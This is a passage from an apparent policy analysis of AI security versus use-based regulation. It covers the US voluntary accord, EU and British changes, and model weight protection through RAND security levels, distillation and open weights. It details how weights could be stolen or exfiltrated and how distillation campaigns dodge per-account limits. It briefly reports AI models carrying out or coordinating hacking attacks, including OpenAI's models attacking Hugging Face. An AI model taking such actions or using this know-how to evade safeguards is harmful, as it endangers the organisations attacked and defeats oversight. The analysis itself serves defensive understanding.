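- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and specifies no common testing method or auditor. Each company therefore chooses who checks it and has considerable freedom over how the checks are done. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

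The signatories have since agreed to some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by then. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has met these dates, although there is no stated penalty for missing one. The accord also allows for its measures to become law later.

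On the day of the signing, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its first renaming came with new priorities, but the second followed a government-wide change of vocabulary, so it is not evidence of a further turn toward security.

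### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief to coordinate AI policy suggests that the president sees AI as a security matter, but the group's scope is wider than that. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, one of the group's vice chairs heads the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and the group's report is to cover civil liberties and the dangers of excessive regulation as well as cybersecurity.

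Under its reported charter, the group will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. This would restore a little of the compulsory reporting that Trump abolished in 2025. The group has 120 days to report, so its deadline would be 1 February 2027 if counted from Clayton's appointment.

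On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a separate Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate prosecutions and other legal action. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI, and will advise on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It also absorbs a task force that the department created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court, so the same unit works on both enforcing security and removing regulation.

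### State laws and the midterm elections

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Trump then tried to weaken state regulation with a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House argued that differing state laws were costly for companies to follow. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and states have continued to regulate both models and uses. Since January 2026, for example, California has had rules for frontier developers and Illinois has had rules against discriminatory AI in employment.

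Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026), which made federal action against these laws less likely. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that the laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will remain the baseline for companies, because Democrats generally want federal rules to set a minimum that states may exceed.

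Some Democratic proposals would turn the administration's voluntary security measures into law. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards from NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. House Democrats have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Others would go much further, such as Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called for a pause on advanced AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

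*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. That may be true compared with October, but *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes that Trump can still veto any bill. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Hearings face neither obstacle, so Congress will probably scrutinise AI policy before it changes the law. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask what CAISSI now does and how leadership and staff changes have affected its independence.

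### The European Union and China

In 2026 the EU delayed its rules on how AI is used, while its powers over AI models took effect on schedule. Under the original AI Act, the high-risk duties would have applied to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. An amending law of July 2026, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An applicant rejected by a ranking tool in early 2027 will therefore lack protections that the original Act would have provided.

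Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to withdraw it from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For now, the EU has stronger powers over frontier developers than over most providers of high-risk systems. The United States also concentrates on frontier models, but the EU's powers are compulsory. The EU's prohibitions on certain uses remain in force, and the delayed duties for high-risk systems are still law, though a second postponement would make it harder to describe the change as a delay.

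China has not turned from AI regulation to AI security. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover both the content and the security of services offered to the public. Since September 2025, it has also required labels on AI-generated material. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a name change like Britain's, from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, would be hard to express in Chinese.

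### Replaced, postponed or renamed

Only the US federal government has replaced regulation with security policy, and only in part. It replaced mandatory reporting with voluntary tests and a voluntary agreement, but kept the power to intervene without warning, as it did with Anthropic. State laws on how AI is used survived. Britain renamed its AI safety institute and narrowed its research, but didn't give up any regulation. The EU postponed obligations covering uses of AI and began to enforce those covering models.

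The American position is also the least settled. If the Super Intelligence Force recommends mandatory incident reports, or Congress requires testing before release, the federal government will be regulating AI again. The requirements would depend mainly on what a model can do rather than what people use it for.

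## The case for putting security first, and the objections

Governments may have turned toward security for good reasons, bad ones, or a mixture. The strongest argument for putting security first has four premises:

1. The gravest harms from AI come from the abilities of a few frontier models, not from particular uses.
2. Rules on use bind only those who obey them, and a stolen, manipulated or uncontained system escapes them.
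3. Governments can specify and test security better than fairness or social harm.
4. Security costs developers less than rules on use do, and more people agree on it.

If all four claims are true, governments should deal with security first. The argument also assumes that governments cannot do everything at once, which is reasonable, since few people know how to test a frontier model and legislatures have limited time. "Security" here covers four tasks, from protecting AI systems to containing agents, and evidence that one is urgent does not show that the others are.

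### The abilities of a few models

In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given only limited release, found software vulnerabilities. The same skill can be used to fix software or break into it, so a rule about the model's declared use could not have controlled it. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access, apparently because it feared the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. In July Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had also helped find an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme.

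HAWK was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly without the key, and a large quantum computer could solve some of the problems used in today's systems. Nobody has built one large enough, but in 2024 NIST published replacement standards designed to resist such a machine. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

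On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on findings by its unreleased models. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that one of them describes a quantum attack on the problems behind both standards. The attack beats earlier ones only when keys are far larger than anyone uses, and at the sizes in use it is much slower than existing attacks. Independent researchers quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said that it would require a computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Still, the result reduced Anthropic's long-term confidence in the type of lattice that the standards use.

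Two days later the US government issued two statements on AI and cryptography. In the first, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. In the second, the NSA alone called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger standards, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

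The NSA signed both statements, and they may differ because they concern different periods. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues this in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*. Spies already copy encrypted data they cannot read, hoping to decrypt it later. A password that expires tomorrow is safe from them, but a medical record or a weapons design may still be sensitive in fifteen years. Encryption that nobody can break today may therefore already be too weak for some of the data it protects.

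Outsiders cannot tell which statement is more accurate. A US official told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, but would not name the companies involved. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote after a briefing that it was "a big deal" but that he could not give all the details, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

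These episodes partly support the first premise. A few companies' models produced discoveries that matter to national security, and no rule on hiring or credit would have applied to those discoveries. But the companies reported them to the government, so the episodes are evidence of dangerous ability but not yet of harm.

Much of the other evidence also comes from companies with an interest in how powerful their models appear. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to carry out 80–90% of a hacking campaign against 30 organisations. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about the campaign's importance. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia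 and New York University, called the individual attacks trivial but was alarmed that the model had largely coordinated them itself. The December statements are stronger evidence because agencies responsible for defending networks acted on them, although those agencies made their assessment with the companies.

The premise is weaker where it refers to "a few" models. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expected frontier models to transform attack and defence within months. CyberScoop reports that the agencies also expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to restrict them. Guarding today's most capable models therefore only delays the spread of these abilities.

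That time is valuable if hospitals, banks and software makers use it to repair their systems. But this is a stronger reason to spend heavily on defence, which still helps once many models have the same abilities, than to build policy around a handful of developers.

### A secure system that refuses loans unfairly

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. Nobody can steal the system's weights, no applicant can manipulate it, and it never does anything outside its assigned task. But the bank trained it on the decisions of loan officers who distrusted people from one district. Both in that district and elsewhere, 800 of every 1,000 applicants would repay. The system approves 400 of every 1,000 applicants from the district and 700 of every 1,000 from elsewhere. Even if everyone it approves repays, it turns away 400 creditworthy people per 1,000 applicants from the district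 and 100 per 1,000 from elsewhere.

This system passes every security test. The measures that protect the model from theft may even make the unfairness harder to discover, because they also keep journalists and rejected applicants from examining it.

A supporter of the second premise can reply that rules on use work well against this bank, which would rather change its system than lose a lawsuit, but fail against a thief or an AI agent that leaves its operator's control. That is true, but it means the two kinds of rule deal with different dangers.

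The premise would also count against laws that work. Burglars ignore the law against burglary, but it still deters some people and lets the police arrest others. Security rules have the same weakness, since they protect a model only if its developer follows them. Protecting a model's weights from theft achieves nothing if the developer publishes them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, witnesses told a House of Commons committee that some models cannot be reliably recalled once people have copied them widely.

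Rules on how AI is used do depend on security, as the case for putting security first assumes. If a bank tests its AI system for fairness and somebody then alters the weights, the test result no longer applies to the system making the decisions. The bank therefore has to secure the system before it can rely on the fairness test, but it still has to run the test.

### Whether security is easier to test

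Some security tests have clear answers. For example, a tester can place a file outside the area where an agent is allowed to work and see whether the agent opens it. But to test for fairness, testers must first decide what fairness means, and reasonable definitions conflict.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 loan applicants in one group would repay, but only 500 of 1,000 in another, perhaps because the second group has lower incomes. A bank whose system predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80% of the first group and 50% of the second. Someone who believes fairness requires equal approval rates would object. But if the bank approved 65% of each group, it would turn away at least 150 people in the first group who would have repaid, and lend to at least 150 in the second who would not. More testing cannot settle which policy is fair, because the disagreement is about values.

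Once a legislature has defined fairness, however, it is often easier to measure than security. The bank can count its past decisions, and a large sample will give a good estimate of how it treats each group. A security tester has no comparable sample, because attackers adapt.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, made a related objection when Britain renamed its institute, but on security grounds rather than over the loss of work on bias. She argued that frontier models themselves endanger national security when defence agencies adopt them, because they have inherent cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive data they were trained on. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could lead to the models being approved before they were ready.

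Khlaaf also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that in the same week the British government agreed to explore with Anthropic how Claude could improve public services. This gives the government a reason to prefer good results when its own institute tests Anthropic's models, though it does not show that anybody softened a test.

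Security also requires choices about values. The Commons committee covering business and science found that AI companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Its November 2026 report lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of definitions for unacceptable harm. The committee wants ministers to decide how much risk society should accept and the institute to supply technical evidence.

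The third premise therefore holds only for some comparisons. It is easier to establish whether an agent stayed within its limits than whether chatbots damage democracy, because there is no agreed measure of that damage. But it is harder to establish whether a model could resist every capable attacker than whether a bank approves equally creditworthy people at equal rates. A government that puts security first because it is easy to test may end up prioritising tests that are easy to run over tests that matter more.

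### Who pays, and who agrees

AI companies have been more willing to support security measures than rules on bias. After the statements of 2 December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle jointly backed the government's call for stronger encryption. Colorado repealed a law that required bias testing and notices to consumers, and replaced it with lighter disclosure rules due to take effect in 2027. *AI Reporter* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Benesch, attributes the repeal to industry pressure and legal challenges.

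But supporting the encryption guidance required little of AI developers, since most of the work falls to other organisations. Every bank, hospital and ministry has to find out where it uses vulnerable encryption and replace it, and CBS News notes that the upgrades are not always easy, cheap or quick. The NSA advised national-security agencies to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once. One report cited by ITPro found that only 27% of companies were on course to take the necessary precautions in time.

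Security would also attract less agreement if governments made it compulsory for developers. The Commons committee wants a new regulator with power to pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a model's release, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. For a company that depends on releasing new models, such an order could cost far more than a bias test. Improvised measures can be expensive too. Transformer quoted Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describing the White House's request about Mythos as part of "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

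It also matters who has agreed. The people the bank's system turns away did not sign any statement with the technology companies. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of US voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The poll shows that voters care about AI, but it does not show that they want security put before fairness. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is still unclear how Congress will respond.

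Supporters of the fourth premise can fairly answer that a modest rule in force protects more people than a strict one that legislators repeal. That is a good reason to begin with measures that companies accept, but it has no bearing on how serious the remaining problems are. A government that took only those measures would let the companies decide which harms it deals with.

### Who now investigates bias and free expression

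Before it was renamed, the British institute had invited researchers to apply for grants to study how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, according to Meyer. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, said the government no longer seemed to see bias as a priority. He found it unclear whether anybody still had a plan to deal with the harms the institute had dropped. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no reply when his article appeared.

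The institute's decision not to focus on freedom of speech could matter even for its security work. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking may also block a journalist who asks how a past attack worked. If the institute tests only whether safeguards refuse dangerous requests, a developer can improve its results by making the model refuse more of everything. Somebody also has to check whether the model answers lawful requests. But there is a case for giving that job to another body, since people may distrust judgments about speech from an institute that works closely with defence and intelligence agencies.

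The government answered that the institute should specialise. Kyle told the chair of the Commons science committee that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and he left bias to other programmes in his department. Specialisation makes sense, because experts in network attacks may know little about discrimination in hiring. But the government's answer works only if another public body has the staff, money and access to do what the institute has stopped doing.

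Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that the existing arrangements were inadequate. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee observes that British laws apply to AI mainly once it is in use, so responsibility falls more on users than on designers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop the release. People may not know that AI played a part in a decision about them, which makes the decision hard to challenge.

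The committee called for a comprehensive bill and a single AI oversight body with power to punish wrongdoing. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, while low-risk ones would face fewer requirements. Some uses, such as subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of biometric data, could become illegal. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the proposed prohibitions also cover the development of some very powerful AI systems. The committee thus wants to regulate both uses and models, and rejects the security-first argument's premise that governments must choose between them.

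Some regulators and politicians think that existing law can do more than the committee believes. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". In a Lords debate in June 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator (Hansard, 2026). He preferred existing regulators to apply shared principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation.

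Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation. Their evidence weakens both the case for replacing them all with one body and the government's assurance that work on bias continues elsewhere. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the government's deadline for answering the committee's September report has passed without any commitments.

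### Political causes of the turn

The four premises are reasons that bear on whether governments should put security first. What caused governments to act when they did is a separate question, and the answer can be correct even if every premise is false.

One cause was a change in political mood that became visible at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. The American position reflected a wish to avoid excessive regulation, while the British government cited concerns about global governance and national security. Britain renamed its institute a few days later. Meyer interpreted the new name as part of a strategy of following the Trump administration, which the timing supports but does not prove.

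Growth policy was another cause. When Kyle announced the new name, he said that the changes would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy". A witness complained to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee that the government's plan for AI set out large ambitions for adoption but little action on risks, and did not mention human rights. A focus on security suits a growth policy because it lets the government promise protection without requiring most businesses that use AI to change what they do.

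Competition with China first encouraged the White House to favour rapid innovation without guardrails, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes. It later became a reason for more protection. In September 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights.

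None of these causes shows the turn was a mistake. A minister who wants to please an ally or attract investment can still be right about the danger of cyberattacks. But the causes help predict which security measures a government will choose. A government that responds mainly to industry and hopes of growth will prefer voluntary tests to compulsory ones, as the US government did in Executive Order 14409.

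Mythos probably helped cause the American turn to security, and it is also an argument for it. The White House had shown little interest in restraining AI companies until the model's abilities worried its own security officials. It then asked Anthropic to limit access to the model, and the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### Priority without replacement

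An argument about what to do first can justify moving people and money; for example, it can justify moving a researcher at the British institute from bias to cyberattacks. It can therefore support the institute's narrower remit, provided that somebody else takes over the work on bias.

The argument for putting security first does not support repealing rules on use. Colorado's decision to drop its bias-testing requirement did not make any model harder to steal. To justify replacing use-based rules with security policy, the argument would need a fifth premise, that such rules obstruct security or compete with it for the same scarce people. This may be true of a small company whose only engineer handles both, but lighter duties for such companies would solve that problem. It is much less plausible for a large bank, where the people who review lending decisions rarely also defend the network.

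"First" also cannot mean that fairness must wait until security is complete. Security work has no end, because attackers learn new methods and developers release new models. A government can give security the larger share of its AI specialists and budget, but other regulators still have to examine decisions like the bank's.

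## Protecting model weights from theft

Protecting an AI system starts with its weights, because whoever copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Gekker and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which introduced the scale most people now use for this problem, estimated that running one costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

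The thief also escapes the filters on the developer's servers, can train away the model's refusals, and can pass the altered model on to others. The developer cannot recall the copies. RAND found that the weights of at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

Weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. They can fill terabytes, so stealing them means moving a lot of data, and most employees can do their work without read access to them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an employee can give away some research methods in a short conversation, or an outsider can read them off a screen. A rival with those methods still has to train a model, but may need less time and money.

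### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing an employee or seizing the building by force. It sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind them. The classes describe operations rather than organisations. An intelligence agency, for example, may run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but save its best people and tools for a handful of OC5 operations.

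Each security level (SL) matches one class and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it is meant to stop | What it requires in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login, software updates and basic staff training |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, with encryption, a record of every copy and outside security reviews |
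| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees (OC3) | Access for few people, through software that makes copying difficult, and two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A network cut off from the outside world, supervised access for everyone, and eight independent layers |

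The biggest change for staff comes at SL3, where the company stops assuming its employees are trustworthy. At SL4 it also stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. One SL4 measure is confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted in memory and only protected hardware can decrypt them.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows theft because model weights are so large. Suppose a model fills two terabytes, and a device on the only outgoing cable lets through 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights would take about 230 days of uninterrupted traffic, even for an intruder with full control of the computers behind the device. But the cable also has to carry the model's answers, and at that rate it could carry roughly 17,000 words a second, enough for about 330 users who each receive 50 words a second. A company with millions of customers needs a much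 faster connection, which would also let a thief copy the weights much faster.

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about this measure. Some thought it very useful with almost no side effects, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. A few believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and a few believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and RAND warned against treating its lists as a complete standard. RAND also worded its definition of SL5 more cautiously. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, but that someone could only "plausibly" claim this for a system at SL5.

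A single weak point can also make the other defenses useless. If a researcher leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine, an attacker can steal that copy instead of breaking into the secure storage.

### Work on the highest level since 2024

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the study's lead author, Sella Nevo, later proposed a national effort to reach that level. A non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, began work in March 2025 and published a first draft standard a year later. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

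The draft confines all work on the most sensitive models to a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights stay in "enclaves", each in a single building, where computers run only code that the company has tested and signed. A cap on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. Anyone who needs to move more data than the cap allows must carry it out on an encrypted drive.

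Several parts of this design may not work. Developers increasingly want to spread training over several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the cap may make this infeasible. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers. The chips are not ready either, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and commercial suppliers do not promise protection against someone who can physically attack the hardware.

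The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and organisation because a company cannot add those quickly. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but it does not commit either company to building anything.

### What developers claim, and what governments offer

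Developers' own promises have been more modest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy for protecting its more dangerous models. The policy's "ASL-3" security standard, part of the company's own scale, was meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known methods. This standard is close to RAND's SL3. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard that would stop state-level thieves, especially if AI began to accelerate AI research dramatically.

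Anthropic scored 10% on one of the evaluation's criteria, whether it had set measurable targets for such protection, because it offered only a vague estimate of the resources it would spend. The public can learn from a list of attackers what a company is trying to do, but not whether a capable thief would fail. A company has good reasons not to publish the details that would settle this.

Some developers appear to have fallen short of even the lower levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, although this was becoming less common. Storing weights this way does not meet RAND's SL2.

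Governments have started to help, though mostly with advice. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI, offers companies technical support with data-centre security. In July, NIST and the American institute released a draft responding to the AI Action Plan's call for standards for high-security data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) names model theft as a major threat and suggests that some high-security sites limit how fast data can enter and leave.

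The draft covers only the machines, storage and networks that run AI. It leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to separate work, although RAND's list of attacks includes all of these. Electronic equipment also gives off signals from which a well-equipped spy can reconstruct data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that existing data-centre standards rarely recommend adequate protection against this outside classified sites.

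The NIST draft is voluntary. In a study of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, RAND found that security standards become established when someone also checks compliance and can enforce it. Some AI laws now require developers to secure their weights, but the federal guidance has no compliance checks or penalties.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, gives a rival less than stealing the weights would. The rival still has to pay for training and learns only what the answers reveal. But RAND included distillation in its list of attacks because its study covered imitating a model as well as copying it.

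Weight theft and distillation call for different defences. Isolating the weights does not prevent distillation, because a rival needs only the answers that the developer sells. The developer must instead identify the rival among its customers, which it can do only by monitoring how they use the service.

In February 2026 three American companies made accusations of this kind. OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of China's DeepSeek had got around its access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

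Such campaigns are hard to spot partly because they spread their queries over many accounts. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy, honest customer could also reach. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on queries from each account, but an attacker with thousands of accounts can stay below it.

The US government then took up the accusations, and a White House memo in April blamed actors based mainly in China. In their warning of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three that Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop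 reports that they also took the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy.

The evidence that large-scale distillation occurred is fairly strong. Three competing companies reported it separately, two of them with figures, and three agencies later backed their accounts. The inference about industrial policy is weaker, because companies that simply wanted cheap training data would have produced much the same traffic.

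It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. The number of questions they asked does not show how much their models learned from the answers. As Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) put it, the White House memo claimed only that distilled models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. When Moonshot released its strong Kimi K3 model in July, US officials called distillation "stealing" and considered sanctions. But Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* noted that nobody outside the company knew how much of the model's ability came from distillation and how much from its engineers' own work. Experts disagreed about how heavily Moonshot and similar companies relied on distillation, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity*.

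### Models that nobody can steal

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Nobody can steal such a model, and RAND saw no value in guarding particular copies of it. But a criminal who downloads the weights can do everything a thief could do with stolen ones, including removing the safeguards. Securing a model's weights therefore limits access to a capability only until an openly released model has it too.

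Open weights also have advantages. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the model later. The software platform Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026. It then signed a letter with Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia asking policymakers not to restrict open models, The Daily Upside reported.

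Researchers can partly measure how long an ability remains exclusive to closed models. That month, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two leading Chinese open models with closed models released earlier. It concludes that the open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in the institute's internal tests of models released from January to September 2025.

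The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The upper figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack. On a 32-step range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

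DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that range than the summary figure suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. The lag for complete attacks could therefore be longer than seven months, though AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it used only a few ranges.

### How much time weight security buys

If a thief had copied Opus 4.6 on the day of its release in February 2026, the theft would have given them a four-month head start on the short tasks. After that, anyone could download GLM-5.2 and get similar results. If the thief had needed three months to break in, the head start would have been only one month.

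If the measured lag holds, perfect protection of a newly released model prevents others from getting its cyber abilities for about 4 to 7 months. That time helps a bank or software company only if it has access to the closed model or to other tools that are good enough. An organisation that takes a year to install fixes would not finish in time.

The estimate depends on when the theft happens. AISI counts from a model's release, but developers have a working model before then. If a thief copies it three months before release, the head start grows to between 7 and 10 months. A spy who stays inside the company can copy each new model and never fall behind. If a thief publishes the stolen weights, the lag disappears because everyone gets the model's abilities at once.

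Better security for model weights would not necessarily lengthen the lag between closed and open models. If open developers are catching up through their own research, guarding American weights does not slow them down. If they are relying on distillation, American companies would have to restrict their services instead. When a company distils a closed model and publishes the result, some of the closed model's ability becomes public even though nobody stole its weights.

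AISI warns that its cyber test results do not support inferences about other abilities. For example, open models could be years behind in designing dangerous viruses, or hardly behind at all. The past lag also does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

### The cost of the highest level

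Critics of SL5, the highest security level, object that it would slow research and favour the largest companies. Much of the evidence supports them on slowing research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers can't run a new program directly on the weights until someone has tested and signed it.

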